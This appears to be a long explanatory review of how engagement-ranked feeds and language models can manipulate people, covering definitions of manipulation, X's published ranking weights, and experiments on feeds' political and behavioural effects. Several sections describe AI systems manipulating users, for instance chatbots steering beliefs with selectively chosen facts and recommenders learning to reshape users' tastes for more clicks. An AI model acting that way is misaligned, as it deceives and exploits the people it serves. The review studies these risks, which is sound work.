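# Manipulation by engagement algorithms and propaganda written by language models: mechanisms, evidence and responses

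## What manipulation and propaganda mean, and how their effects are measured

Recommender systems pick the posts, videos and products that a user sees, and language models write text and hold conversations. Both kinds of AI system can change what people believe and do. Researchers disagree about when such a change counts as manipulation and how large it usually is.

A recommender system selects a few items for one user from a pool too large for anyone to look through, and puts them in order. On a social network, it typically uses a model trained on records of past behaviour to estimate how likely the user is to click on each candidate post, reply to it, share it or keep watching. The platform combines these estimates into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Clicks, replies, shares and viewing time are called engagement, and a feed ordered this way is called an engagement-ranked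 feed. A post can get the same high score by informing the user or by enraging them.

A language model learns from a very large body of text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. After this first stage, it can continue almost any text, including manipulative text, because the novels and online arguments it learned from contain plenty of it. Developers then shape the model's behavior through post-training. In one common form, people compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their approval, and developers train the language model further to give answers that the second model scores highly. A chatbot is a language model offered as a conversation partner. Unlike a feed, which mostly selects content other people have made, a chatbot writes its messages during the conversation and can answer objections.

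### Persuasion, manipulation, propaganda, influence operations

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Some philosophers use the word only for the fair kind. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), for example, limits it to influence that gives people reasons they can reflect on and evaluate. The broad sense suits experiments better, because a change in questionnaire answers looks the same whether a good argument or a trick caused it.

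Manipulation is unfair influence that works by deceiving people, concealing the influence or exploiting their weaknesses, rather than by giving them reasons they could assess.

Propaganda is organised communication, true or false, meant to move a public toward the sponsor's ends. An influence operation is a coordinated campaign to shift opinion or behaviour, usually while hiding who is behind it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) also defines such operations by their covert or deceptive character, not by whether their messages are true. A ministry that puts up posters under its own name is making propaganda. If it pays people to post the same message while posing as ordinary citizens, it is running an influence operation, even if every post is accurate. Some operations don't need to convince anyone, because they aim only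 to distract people by crowding out an unwelcome story.

### What makes influence manipulative

The most influential account holds that manipulation is wrong because it is hidden. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), by Susser and colleagues, defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Their longer article illustrates this with a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late. If she argues that summer shoppers stay out longer, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them, and they can consider what she says and decline. If she threatens to fire them, she is coercing them. The threat leaves them one acceptable option, but they understand their situation and still make the choice themselves. Manipulation interferes with how people choose, and it has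 to stay hidden to do so, because people who notice an attempt to steer them take it into account like any other fact.

On this account, the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation is that the influence is intentionally hidden. Manipulators usually exploit a bias or a low mood, but they don't have to say anything false or cause harm. Susser and colleagues imagine a person who worries about gaining weight but plans an evening of drinking. Friends quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, and the person stays sober. The friends have used information to manipulate the person into a decision that the person agrees is better.

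Critics reply that much manipulation happens openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the examples of nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are hard to miss. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, adds subscriptions that are quick to start but exhausting to cancel. Susser and colleagues answer the guilt trip example by arguing that a person who knows about the pressure either cannot resist it, and so is coerced, or can resist it and gives in for bad reasons. This answer keeps their definition consistent, but it excludes cases that most people would readily call manipulation.

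Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* what manipulation could mean when no person intends to manipulate. They found that existing definitions draw on four criteria, each of which is hard to apply.

| Criterion | What it asks | Where it gets difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Would changing the user raise the reward the system receives in training? | A system may never act on an incentive, and may do the same thing by chance without one |
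| Intent | Does the system behave as if it planned the change to reach an objective? | Researchers have no agreed test, but without this criterion accidents count as manipulation |
| Covertness | How far is the user unaware of the attempt? | The user may be ignorant of the method, of the training, or of the system's very presence |
| Harm | Is the user worse off than without the system's action? | Someone has to choose the comparison and judge which changes are bad |

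Incentive is the easiest of the four to analyse. The analyst draws a causal diagram and looks for a path from the system's actions, through the user, to its reward. A recommender that maximises engagement over many months has such a path, because its reward rises if the user becomes easier to engage. One proposed test for intent is whether the system would change its behaviour if that behaviour stopped having the effect. Intent in this sense does not imply consciousness. Harm has to be measured against a baseline, and "without the recommender" could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a definition of manipulation, but they think covertness is probably a prerequisite.

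### Three hard cases

The first case is a chatbot that argues for a tax rise with thirty accurate statistics. If users know it is arguing one side and can ask for the other, this looks like ordinary persuasion. If the operator gave it a goal that users cannot see, it resembles the example of the friends with their articles. True statements can also mislead through selection. Carroll and colleagues give the example of keeping someone off a plane by mentioning real recent crashes. Thirty statistics in a few minutes are also hard to count as reasons a person could assess, because hardly anyone will check them. A chatbot can therefore manipulate with accurate claims, and much depends on what it left out and whether the user knows its purpose.

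The accounts differ more sharply over a feed whose designers meant no harm. Susser and colleagues require intended concealment, so engineers who only wanted longer sessions have not manipulated anyone. However, they also call a practice manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to manipulate. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) goes further and allows intent to be inferred from the designer, the product, the user or the foreseeable effect. By the criteria of Carroll and colleagues, the feed has an incentive and probably operates covertly, but harm is open to dispute and intent is the hardest to establish. They note that companies have had to manually demote angry posts and clickbait. This is some evidence that the systems had learned to favour such material, although supply and demand among users could explain part of it.

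Klenk considers influence manipulative when it aims to be effective and its method is not chosen to reveal reasons to the target. By that definition, a feed that selects posts because they hold attention is manipulative, whatever anyone intended. The definition may be too broad, because it also seems to cover dressing up for a job interview, which people do because it works and which Klenk treats as harmless when criticising other definitions. It seems safer to say, more narrowly, that a feed manipulates to the extent that it gets its results by exploiting weaknesses, even if its engineers have good intentions.

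In the third case, a party's campaigner, wearing the party's badge, tells voters that the rival party will abolish pensions, knowing this to be false. The campaigner is open about who is speaking and why, but Susser and colleagues' account of covertness also covers people who are misled about how they are being influenced. Their example is the car dealer threatening dismissals that she has no authority to carry out. Her staff know that she is pressing them but are wrong about how. Carroll and colleagues also treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Naming the source therefore does not stop a lie from being manipulative, whereas revealing the operator's goal might well change how users treat the chatbot with its statistics.

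A definition that lists different forms of manipulation, joined by "or", covers all this. Klenk objects that such definitions don't explain what the forms have in common, and that a remedy for one form, such as a disclaimer, may not work against another. The second point is correct, but it is less clear that it counts against the definition, since different forms do need different remedies.

### How researchers measure an effect

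Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", which means that a lie nobody believes is only an attempt at manipulation. If a system has manipulated people, or persuaded them at all, they now think or act differently from how they would have without it. Researchers can't directly observe how a single person would have thought or acted without the system, so they estimate the difference by comparing groups.

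Suppose a campaign group wants to know whether its chatbot raises support for a new tram line. It recruits 20,000 people and invites a randomly chosen half, the treatment group, to talk with the chatbot. The other half, the control group, is not invited. A week later everyone rates their support for the tram from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the treatment group 52.

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about. The control group's answers are therefore an estimate of what the treatment group would have said without the invitation. The difference is 2 percentage points, meaning one percentage, or one score on a 0 to 100 scale, minus the other. It is an average, so everybody could have moved by 2 points, or one person in twenty by 40. The number of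 participants also matters. If answers vary by a typical amount, the margin of error in this experiment is about 0.7 points either way. With 1,000 people in each group it would be about 2.2 points, and the researchers could not distinguish a 2-point difference from chance.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 2-point effect is 2/25, or 0.08 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, a difference of 0.16 points between groups would be an effect of the same size.

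Now suppose that only 2,500 of the 10,000 people invited ever opened the chat. The 2 points are the assignment effect, the average over everyone assigned to the treatment, including those who ignored it. (Researchers call it the "intention to treat" effect.) If the invitation by itself changed nobody's mind, the whole difference must come from the quarter who talked with the chatbot, and the average effect on them was

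2 ÷ 0.25 = 8 percentage points.

Both figures are correct. The first measures the campaign's effect on a population free to ignore it, and the second measures a conversation's effect on people who accept one. The 8-point effect may not apply to people who never opened the chat, because they might have reacted differently.

Without a control group, comparing people who talked with people who did not can overstate the effect, because the two groups may have held different views from the start. Suppose the talkers averaged 64 afterwards and the others 48, a difference of 16 points. If the talkers already liked trams more and would have averaged 56 without any conversation, the true effect is 8 points.

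Experiments on chatbots commonly use this kind of outcome. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) measures the effect of manipulation by how much beliefs shift. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) combines a 0 to 100 belief scale with tasks that test whether participants will act.

### Why posts and views do not measure influence

Reports on influence operations tend instead to count accounts removed, posts published, views and shares. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) point out in *Maps Without Destinations* that a person may see a message without taking it in, take it in without believing it, and believe it without acting on it. A view records, at most, the first of those steps. Publishing more can even backfire by tiring the audience or drawing attention to the other side. They want to measure how much behaviour changed compared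 with what would have happened anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) had similarly asked for a baseline, a reason to connect an action with a specific change, and a way to track that change in the audience.

Exposure to a persuasive message can have very little effect. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's analysis of 49 field experiments, whose best estimate was that campaign contact had an average effect close to zero on candidate choice in US general elections. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study that found no substantial effect on the political attitudes of Twitter users who had interacted with accounts run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which posed as Americans online. That study compared these users with people who had not interacted with the accounts, without random assignment, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment.

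Some operations do have a clear effect. In 2016 the same agency used Facebook to organise both a protest and a counter-protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston. People turned up, and no experiment is needed to show the agency's effect because there would have been no event without it. Such cases are unusual, though, and the people who run operations have reasons to exaggerate their success. Goldstein and colleagues note that intelligence agencies have historically inflated the impact of their campaigns for bureaucratic gain.

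### The 2023 forecast

Goldstein and colleagues wrote for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the AI company OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory. They drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts and published in January 2023. They predicted that language models would change who runs influence operations, how they run them and what the messages contain.

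The reasoning starts from the limits that money, clumsy writing and discovery place on campaigns. Cheaper text would attract more propagandists and favor propaganda-for-hire firms that automate their writing. Campaigns would grow, and expensive methods such as testing messages across several platforms would become affordable. New methods would also appear, such as one-to-one conversations with chatbots. Models could write convincingly for audiences whose language or culture the propagandist barely knows. They could also word every post differently, which would remove the copied text that often exposes an operation.

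The forecasters were highly confident that language models would be useful to propagandists, but much less confident about exactly how. They called the exercise speculative and listed among the unknowns when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public. Chatbots have since given the public such tools. OpenAI added in its summary that keeping the best models private would not stop propagandists from using language models, because they would turn to open-source ones.

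In their analysis, an operation needs a model, access to it, a way to distribute the text and an audience that the text affects. Most of the predicted changes are in how campaigns are produced and run, and investigators can look for those in the operations they expose. The prediction that messages would become more persuasive is about the audience, so testing it requires a comparison like the one with the tram line.

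## How engagement-ranked feeds choose posts, and how they can change the user

Most large platforms gather a pool of candidate posts, predict what the user will do with each one, score the posts on those predictions, and then adjust the order. Later, they train the system on what the user actually did. Outsiders can see these steps best at X, formerly Twitter, because it published much of its code in March 2023 and has released newer versions since.

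### Gathering candidates and predicting actions

X has too many posts to score all of them for every user, so the system first fetches a small selection. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found from the code X released in 2025 that each request for the "For You" feed fetches about 1,700 posts. Some come from accounts the user follows. The system finds the rest among accounts the user doesn't follow, using models of the user's interests and past interactions. In the newer version that xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) describes, one neural network condenses the user's history into a list of numbers and another does the same for each post. The system then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

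Short-video apps work on a larger scale. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese platform with over 400 million daily users. Its system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores those, and sends the top 10 to 20 to the phone.

Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of a fixed list of actions on each candidate post. In May 2026, X's list had fifteen actions. Eleven were signs of interest, such as liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo or following the author. The other four were signs of dislike: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, and it works from the user's record of likes, replies and shares. It scores each candidate separately, so a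 post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch.

The 2026 list includes "dwell", which means lingering on a post. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted that Twitter's formula apparently left dwell out. He approved, because people will stop to stare at trashy posts that they would never share. A system that counts staring as interest will show them more such posts.

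### From predictions to a score

The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = sum over all actions of (weight × predicted probability)

The probabilities are forecasts that the model learns from data. The company sets the weights, which determine how much each kind of reaction counts. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply.

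Suppose the model expects a user to like post A with a probability of 10% and to reply to it with a probability of 0.5%. For post B, it puts both probabilities at 3%. Leaving out all other actions, the scores are

A: 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5 = 0.05 + 0.0675 ≈ 0.12

B: 0.03 × 0.5 + 0.03 × 13.5 = 0.015 + 0.405 = 0.42.

Post B ranks higher, although the user is less than a third as likely to like it. Nearly all of its score comes from the chance of a reply, whether grateful or insulting.

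Other readings of the 2023 weights differ. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives a reply the same weight as 27 reposts, twice the figure that follows from Li and Gao's numbers. Twitter changed the file at least once soon after publishing it, which may explain the difference. Bekavac and Mayer cite a ratio of 27 likes to a reply, which fits a reply weight of 13.5.

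On 13 August 2026 X published the weights it was then using. The Russian trade-press report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists them.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or sending by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
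| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

With these weights, post A scores 0.075 and post B scores 0.165. B still ranks first, but its score is now 2.2 times A's, down from about 3.6 times.

The large negative weight on reports multiplies the probability that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. Readers of the code had concluded that one report must cancel 468 likes, and a day later X added a note to correct them. The probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the probability of a like. Still, even a small predicted chance of a negative reaction can matter a great deal. A 0.4% chance that the user taps "not interested" would cancel post B's entire score.

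X keeps changing the weights it gives to user actions. Mick, a user who reads each code release, later reported in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" a weight of −55.72. Mick also found that X now labels posts that fish for replies and that, according to X's description, these posts get no ranking credit for predicted replies. The final switch for this rule is not in the public code, so Mick could not confirm that it is active.

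### Re-ordering and retraining

X adjusts the ranking after it scores the posts. In the August 2026 settings, it multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author. If this applied to post B, its score would drop to about 0.12, which is still higher than post A's. Each further post by the same author keeps a smaller share of its score, down to a minimum of a quarter. A separate component moves similar posts apart, another lifts some posts from small accounts to around fifteenth place, and a safety filter hides posts with labels such as spam from people who don't follow the author.

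How many people see a post depends on how its first viewers react and how the system responds to those reactions, so none of these multipliers translates directly into audience size. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned against concluding that those posts reached two to four times as many people.

In the last step, the system trains on what the user liked, skipped or watched to the end to make its next predictions. The feed's choices therefore shape what the system learns. If it rarely shows someone videos about sport, it collects little information about whether that person would enjoy them, and may keep underestimating their interest in sport indefinitely.

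Platforms differ in how quickly their feeds respond to users. Habib, Stoldt and colleagues (2024) ran controlled experiments on YouTube, Reddit and X for *Uncovering the Interaction Equation*. YouTube's home page changed most in response to likes and what an account had passively watched. Reddit's depended almost entirely on which communities the account had joined. X's changed moderately, mainly when the account followed someone, though these tests predate X's current model.

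Other companies disclose less about their formulas than X does. Habib and colleagues conclude from YouTube's public documents that it relies mainly on implicit signals, above all watch time, and that the exact weights are unclear. Reddit predicts views, votes, comments and subscriptions, but does not disclose its scoring function. Luo and colleagues studied a Chinese platform that weights predicted viewing time, likes and shares according to its business goals. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, appears to be moving in the same direction as X. Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive telling investors that the company is merging language models with its recommendation systems.

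Even X has published only part of its feed system. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in the 2025 code where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. In August 2026 X released some of what was missing, including the weights and the filtering code, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

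### What adding up reactions rewards

In a weighted sum, one kind of reaction can make up for the lack of another, so a post that few people would reply to can still score well if enough people would like or repost it. Li and Gao argue that this favours unreliable sources, because posts from those sources draw more one-click reactions and fewer written responses.

As part of their evidence, they compared real posts from the 2024 US election campaign that linked to low-credibility websites with posts that linked to high-credibility ones and had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of all replies, reposts and quotes for the average low-credibility post, and 46.4% for the average high-credibility post.

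The remaining evidence comes from simulation. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm, ran it on simulated users and tried 2,083 sets of weights. About three quarters of these shifted exposure further toward the low-credibility posts. Counting only replies and quotes barely helped, and the August 2026 weights made no significant difference. If the simulation is right, changing the weights will not fix the problem, and a platform would have to replace the weighted sum with a different kind of formula.

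They treat replies as a sign of thought, because people have to read a post and write something to reply. This is doubtful on a platform where many replies are quarrels. Unreliable posts may get fewer replies, and giving replies a large weight may also reward posts that start fights. The second possibility raises the question of whether users want to see what they respond to.

### Stated and revealed preference

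An engagement score relies on revealed preference, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want, which can differ from their stated preference, meaning what they say they want when asked. For example, someone may write three angry replies to a post and still wish the feed had never shown it.

Milli and co-authors measured this difference on Twitter in February 2023, shortly before the company published its code. They recruited 806 users in the United States, who took part a total of 1,730 times. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from the user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets from both feeds in random order, reporting what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because each person rated both feeds, differences between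 people cannot explain the results. The researchers registered their outcome measures and analysis in advance and needed no help from Twitter.

The tweets that the algorithm picked expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological one, and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 38%. After reading the ranked tweets, users felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

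Users rated the ranked feed slightly higher than the chronological one overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. The mismatch between what the algorithm showed and what users wanted was therefore in political tweets, not in the feed as a whole. Among political tweets, anger was also by far the emotion that the algorithm amplified most.

The audit also found no sign that ranking cut users off from political opponents. Opponents' tweets made up 16% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological one. When the researchers re-sorted the same tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but largely because opponents' tweets dropped out.

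These figures describe the first ten tweets and how people felt right after reading them. Longer experiments are needed to show whether such feelings add up to lasting political attitudes. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Americans in general. Because the audit compared two whole feeds, it cannot show which weight or stage caused the extra anger. It may well understate the effect, because if people had already learned to write the kind of tweet the algorithm promotes, those tweets would fill the chronological feed as well.

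The pattern seems to have continued after the 2023 algorithm. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), a newer paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences found that X's feed prioritized engagement above everything else. The feed also showed people who called themselves Democrats more posts designed to enrage, for reasons that remain unclear.

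### Why changing tastes can pay

What people watch can change what they like, and a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period may get more engagement by shifting users' tastes. The description above leaves this out because it treats tastes as fixed and the system as only estimating them, well or badly.

Take a user whose present tastes earn the system 0.5 clicks a round. The system could instead show material that the user does not much care for yet, which earns only 0.3. After two such rounds the user has acquired a taste for it, and from then on it earns 0.8. Over ten rounds, the totals are

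serving the present taste: 10 × 0.5 = 5.0 clicks

changing the taste first: 2 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.8 = 7.0 clicks.

Whether the system learns to change the user's tastes depends largely on how many rounds of clicks it is trained to maximize. Changing them earns fewer clicks over three rounds, 1.4 against 1.5, but more in total from the fourth round on. A system trained to get only the next click has no reason to accept 0.3 clicks when it could get 0.5. It might still change the user's tastes, but only by accident. Because the system is rewarded only for clicks, the calculation is the same whether the new taste is for string quartets or conspiracy videos.

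Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) argued in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that training a feed only on immediate reactions may not be enough to prevent it from learning to change its users. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes the data it will later receive, for instance by changing its users. In small simulated environments, they trained systems on immediate reward alone, and added an outer process that repeatedly compared several copies of a system and kept the best performers. The incentive to change the environment could then return, because copies that had made later rewards easier to get scored better. A company that runs several versions of its feed for weeks and keeps the one with the highest usage is doing something similar, even if each version only predicts the next click.

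In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and other co-authors looked for a way to catch the problem before release. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would change users' tastes. They compared the predicted changes with a baseline, such as how tastes would drift without the system's interference, and penalised recommenders whose predicted changes strayed too far from it. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided the manipulative strategies and still held users' attention. Someone must still decide which changes in taste are acceptable, the same difficulty Carroll and colleagues later found in judging harm.

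Both works present theory and test it on simulated users, whose tastes change by rules the researchers wrote. They show that the incentive exists under certain kinds of training and that a learning system can discover and act on it. They don't measure how easily a feed can change a real person's tastes, and the size of the gain in the toy case depends entirely on that. X's published formula adds up predicted reactions to a single post and has no term for how the user might change over time. Any longer-term pressure would have to come from how the company chooses its models and weights.

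### A field experiment on the feedback loop

Luo and colleagues traced how users and a ranking system affect each other, using data from real users of a Chinese short-video platform. The platform wanted to discourage late-night use, so it had 28 celebrities record short clips kindly telling viewers to go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When one of them used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system added a small bonus to the scores of the sleep reminders until one had appeared in that user's feed. Everyone else got the usual ranking. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each group.

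The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect. During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. These figures compare everyone assigned to each group, although only 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the control group saw a reminder. There was no effect on people who did not open the app at night during the campaign, or on the viewing of live streams, to which the bonus did not apply. Both results suggest that the experiment worked as designed.

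Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign. This percentage probably overstates the change, because it divides the extra time by the average late-night use of all users who saw no reminder, many of whom are never on the app at that hour. The people who saw a reminder were already night users, so the extra minutes were a smaller proportion of their usual late-night use.

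The effect also outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks and then returned to normal. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week, after the platform had switched off the bonus. The campaign had directly promoted at most one video to each treated user, in a feed that offers about 400 a day.

Luo and colleagues explain this by arguing that the system had been underestimating how much some users liked celebrity entertainment, and had shown them too little of it to correct the estimate. On their account, the reminders forced the system to show more, and it learned from users' responses and kept recommending similar material after the campaign. Changes in the feeds fit this account. Games rose from 3.9% to about 4.1% of recommended videos and stayed there. The shares of anime and sport also rose, while those of books, cars and news fell. The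 categories that gained most tended to be those that already appeared often in the feeds of celebrity fans.

The change in the feeds was observed, but its cause is inferred, and other explanations are possible. The clips may simply have advertised celebrities. Luo and colleagues tested this by checking how often users played the videos that the system recommended to them. The rate rose in almost every category, which is hard to attribute to celebrity advertising and easier to explain if the system had become better at matching videos to people. Habit is harder to rule out, since someone who has stayed up late for a week may keep doing so. The time of day could also explain some of the change in the feeds, because the platform's ranking takes it into account and the treatment group was watching more at night. Celebrity entertainment was also only 0.6% above its normal share in the weeks after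 the campaign, while games were up by 3.9%, which counts slightly against the main explanation.

If Luo and colleagues are right, the system uncovered a taste that these users already had, whereas in the toy case the system creates the taste. The two cases would look much the same in the platform's logs, which record what people watched and for how long.

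## What experiments show about the effects of feeds

For weeks, the sleep reminders that Luo and colleagues studied changed what people watched. Researchers have also compared users of an ordinary ranked feed with users of an unranked or differently ranked one to learn whether feeds change political views, feelings and people's control over their own time.

### Taking the ranking away

During the 2020 US election, outside academics worked with Meta on several such experiments. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed with the newest posts first and left a control group on the default ranked feed. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December.

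Users spent much less time on a chronological feed, with a drop of 21% on Facebook (Eckles, *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions*, 2023). The chronological feed also raised the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds and reduced uncivil content by almost half (Iyer, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, 2023). But the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, issue polarisation (how far apart people are on policy) or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than toward the other).

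A finding of "no significant change" doesn't rule out a small change. Eckles, a former Facebook employee, puts the standard errors for the survey answers at 0.01 standard deviations or more, so the margin of error is at least 0.02 either way. Before seeing the results, Eckles had predicted effects of 0.02 or less, which even this experiment could easily have missed. In the results that Eckles examined, one outcome, news knowledge, did change, falling by 0.035 standard deviations. Eckles had expected a drop because people who use Facebook less see less news there.

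Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the control group in Guess and colleagues' experiment did not see Facebook's usual feed. During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking, meant to demote news from untrustworthy sources after the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period.

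The objection mainly concerns what people saw. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which readers could take to mean that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and applied throughout the experiment, the gap without them would have been

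1 − (1 − 0.409) ÷ (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.22,

or 22%, about half the reported figure. This is only a rough guide, because the timing of most of the changes is not public and the two teams define untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues don't think that is enough, because the system changed while the study was running.

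The finding on attitudes still holds, but it is narrower than it first looked. Over three months, a chronological feed had no detectable effect on attitudes compared with a ranked feed that Meta had cleaned up for part of that time.

Some critics also worry about Meta's involvement. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* states that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and could not censor findings. Michael Wagner, the project's official outside observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

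*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2024) reports an experiment on a TikTok-like Indian platform with nearly 200 million users. One million randomly chosen users received random posts, while four million kept their personalised feeds. Users had consented through the terms of service, so the sample did not depend on volunteers. In one of the Meta experiments, by comparison, only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part.

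Kalra tracked political posts that attacked India's Muslim minority and that a Google tool rated as toxic. In the first month, people with random feeds viewed 27% fewer of these posts and spent 35% less time on the platform. They also viewed 14% fewer posts overall (about 212 instead of 247), so roughly half of the reduction in toxic posts came from people looking at less of everything.

Sharing of hateful posts fell by only 20%, because people shared a larger proportion of the ones they saw. This result came mainly from those who had seen the most hateful material before the experiment. They looked for posts the feed no longer showed them, and reported spending more time on other platforms. A later survey of about 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, and could rule out a change of even one percentage point on an index of progressive views. Kalra concludes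 that existing tastes explain most of what people do online in the short run. That seems right for people who already have those tastes, but the experiment can't show how they got them.

### Switching the ranking on

Guess and colleagues and Kalra removed ranking from the feeds of people who were used to it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also assigned a ranked feed to people who had been using a chronological one. In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. That summer, without X's cooperation, the researchers paid active users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,759 the ranked one.

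Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed ended up with more conservative views than those who stayed on the chronological one. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all the questions on policy and current news moved by 0.12 standard deviations. These are the effects of being assigned to a feed, though about 85% of participants said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

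Switching the ranking off did not move people back. The same index changed by 0.017 standard deviations, which was not distinguishable from zero. The group that started on the ranked feed was three times as large as the other group, so a shortage of participants can't explain this result. The margin of error was about 0.04, small enough to rule out a reversal close to 0.12.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Some participants used a browser extension to collect posts from both feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Political activists' posts made up 27.3% of the ranked feed and 21.5% of the chronological one, while news organisations' posts made up 11.3% and 26.7%. People who switched to the ranked feed were then more likely to follow conservative activists. Following an account also puts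 its posts into the chronological feed, so switching the ranking off does not remove them. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked feed than in those of people who had never switched.

The results for long-time users of the ranked feed fit this account. By the end of the seven weeks, 40.9% of people newly assigned to that feed expressed what the researchers coded as anti-Zelensky sentiment, compared with 41.0% of those who had used it all along and 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The new users seem to have caught up in seven weeks, but the match could be a coincidence because the long-time users are a different kind of people.

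That difference also weakens the explanation. No participant had the ranking switched on and then off again, so the claim that its effect persists rests on comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds. People on the chronological feed were somewhat older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such traits, but they could not adjust for unmeasured ones, such as a wish to be in control. They also knew which accounts people followed for fewer than half of the participants.

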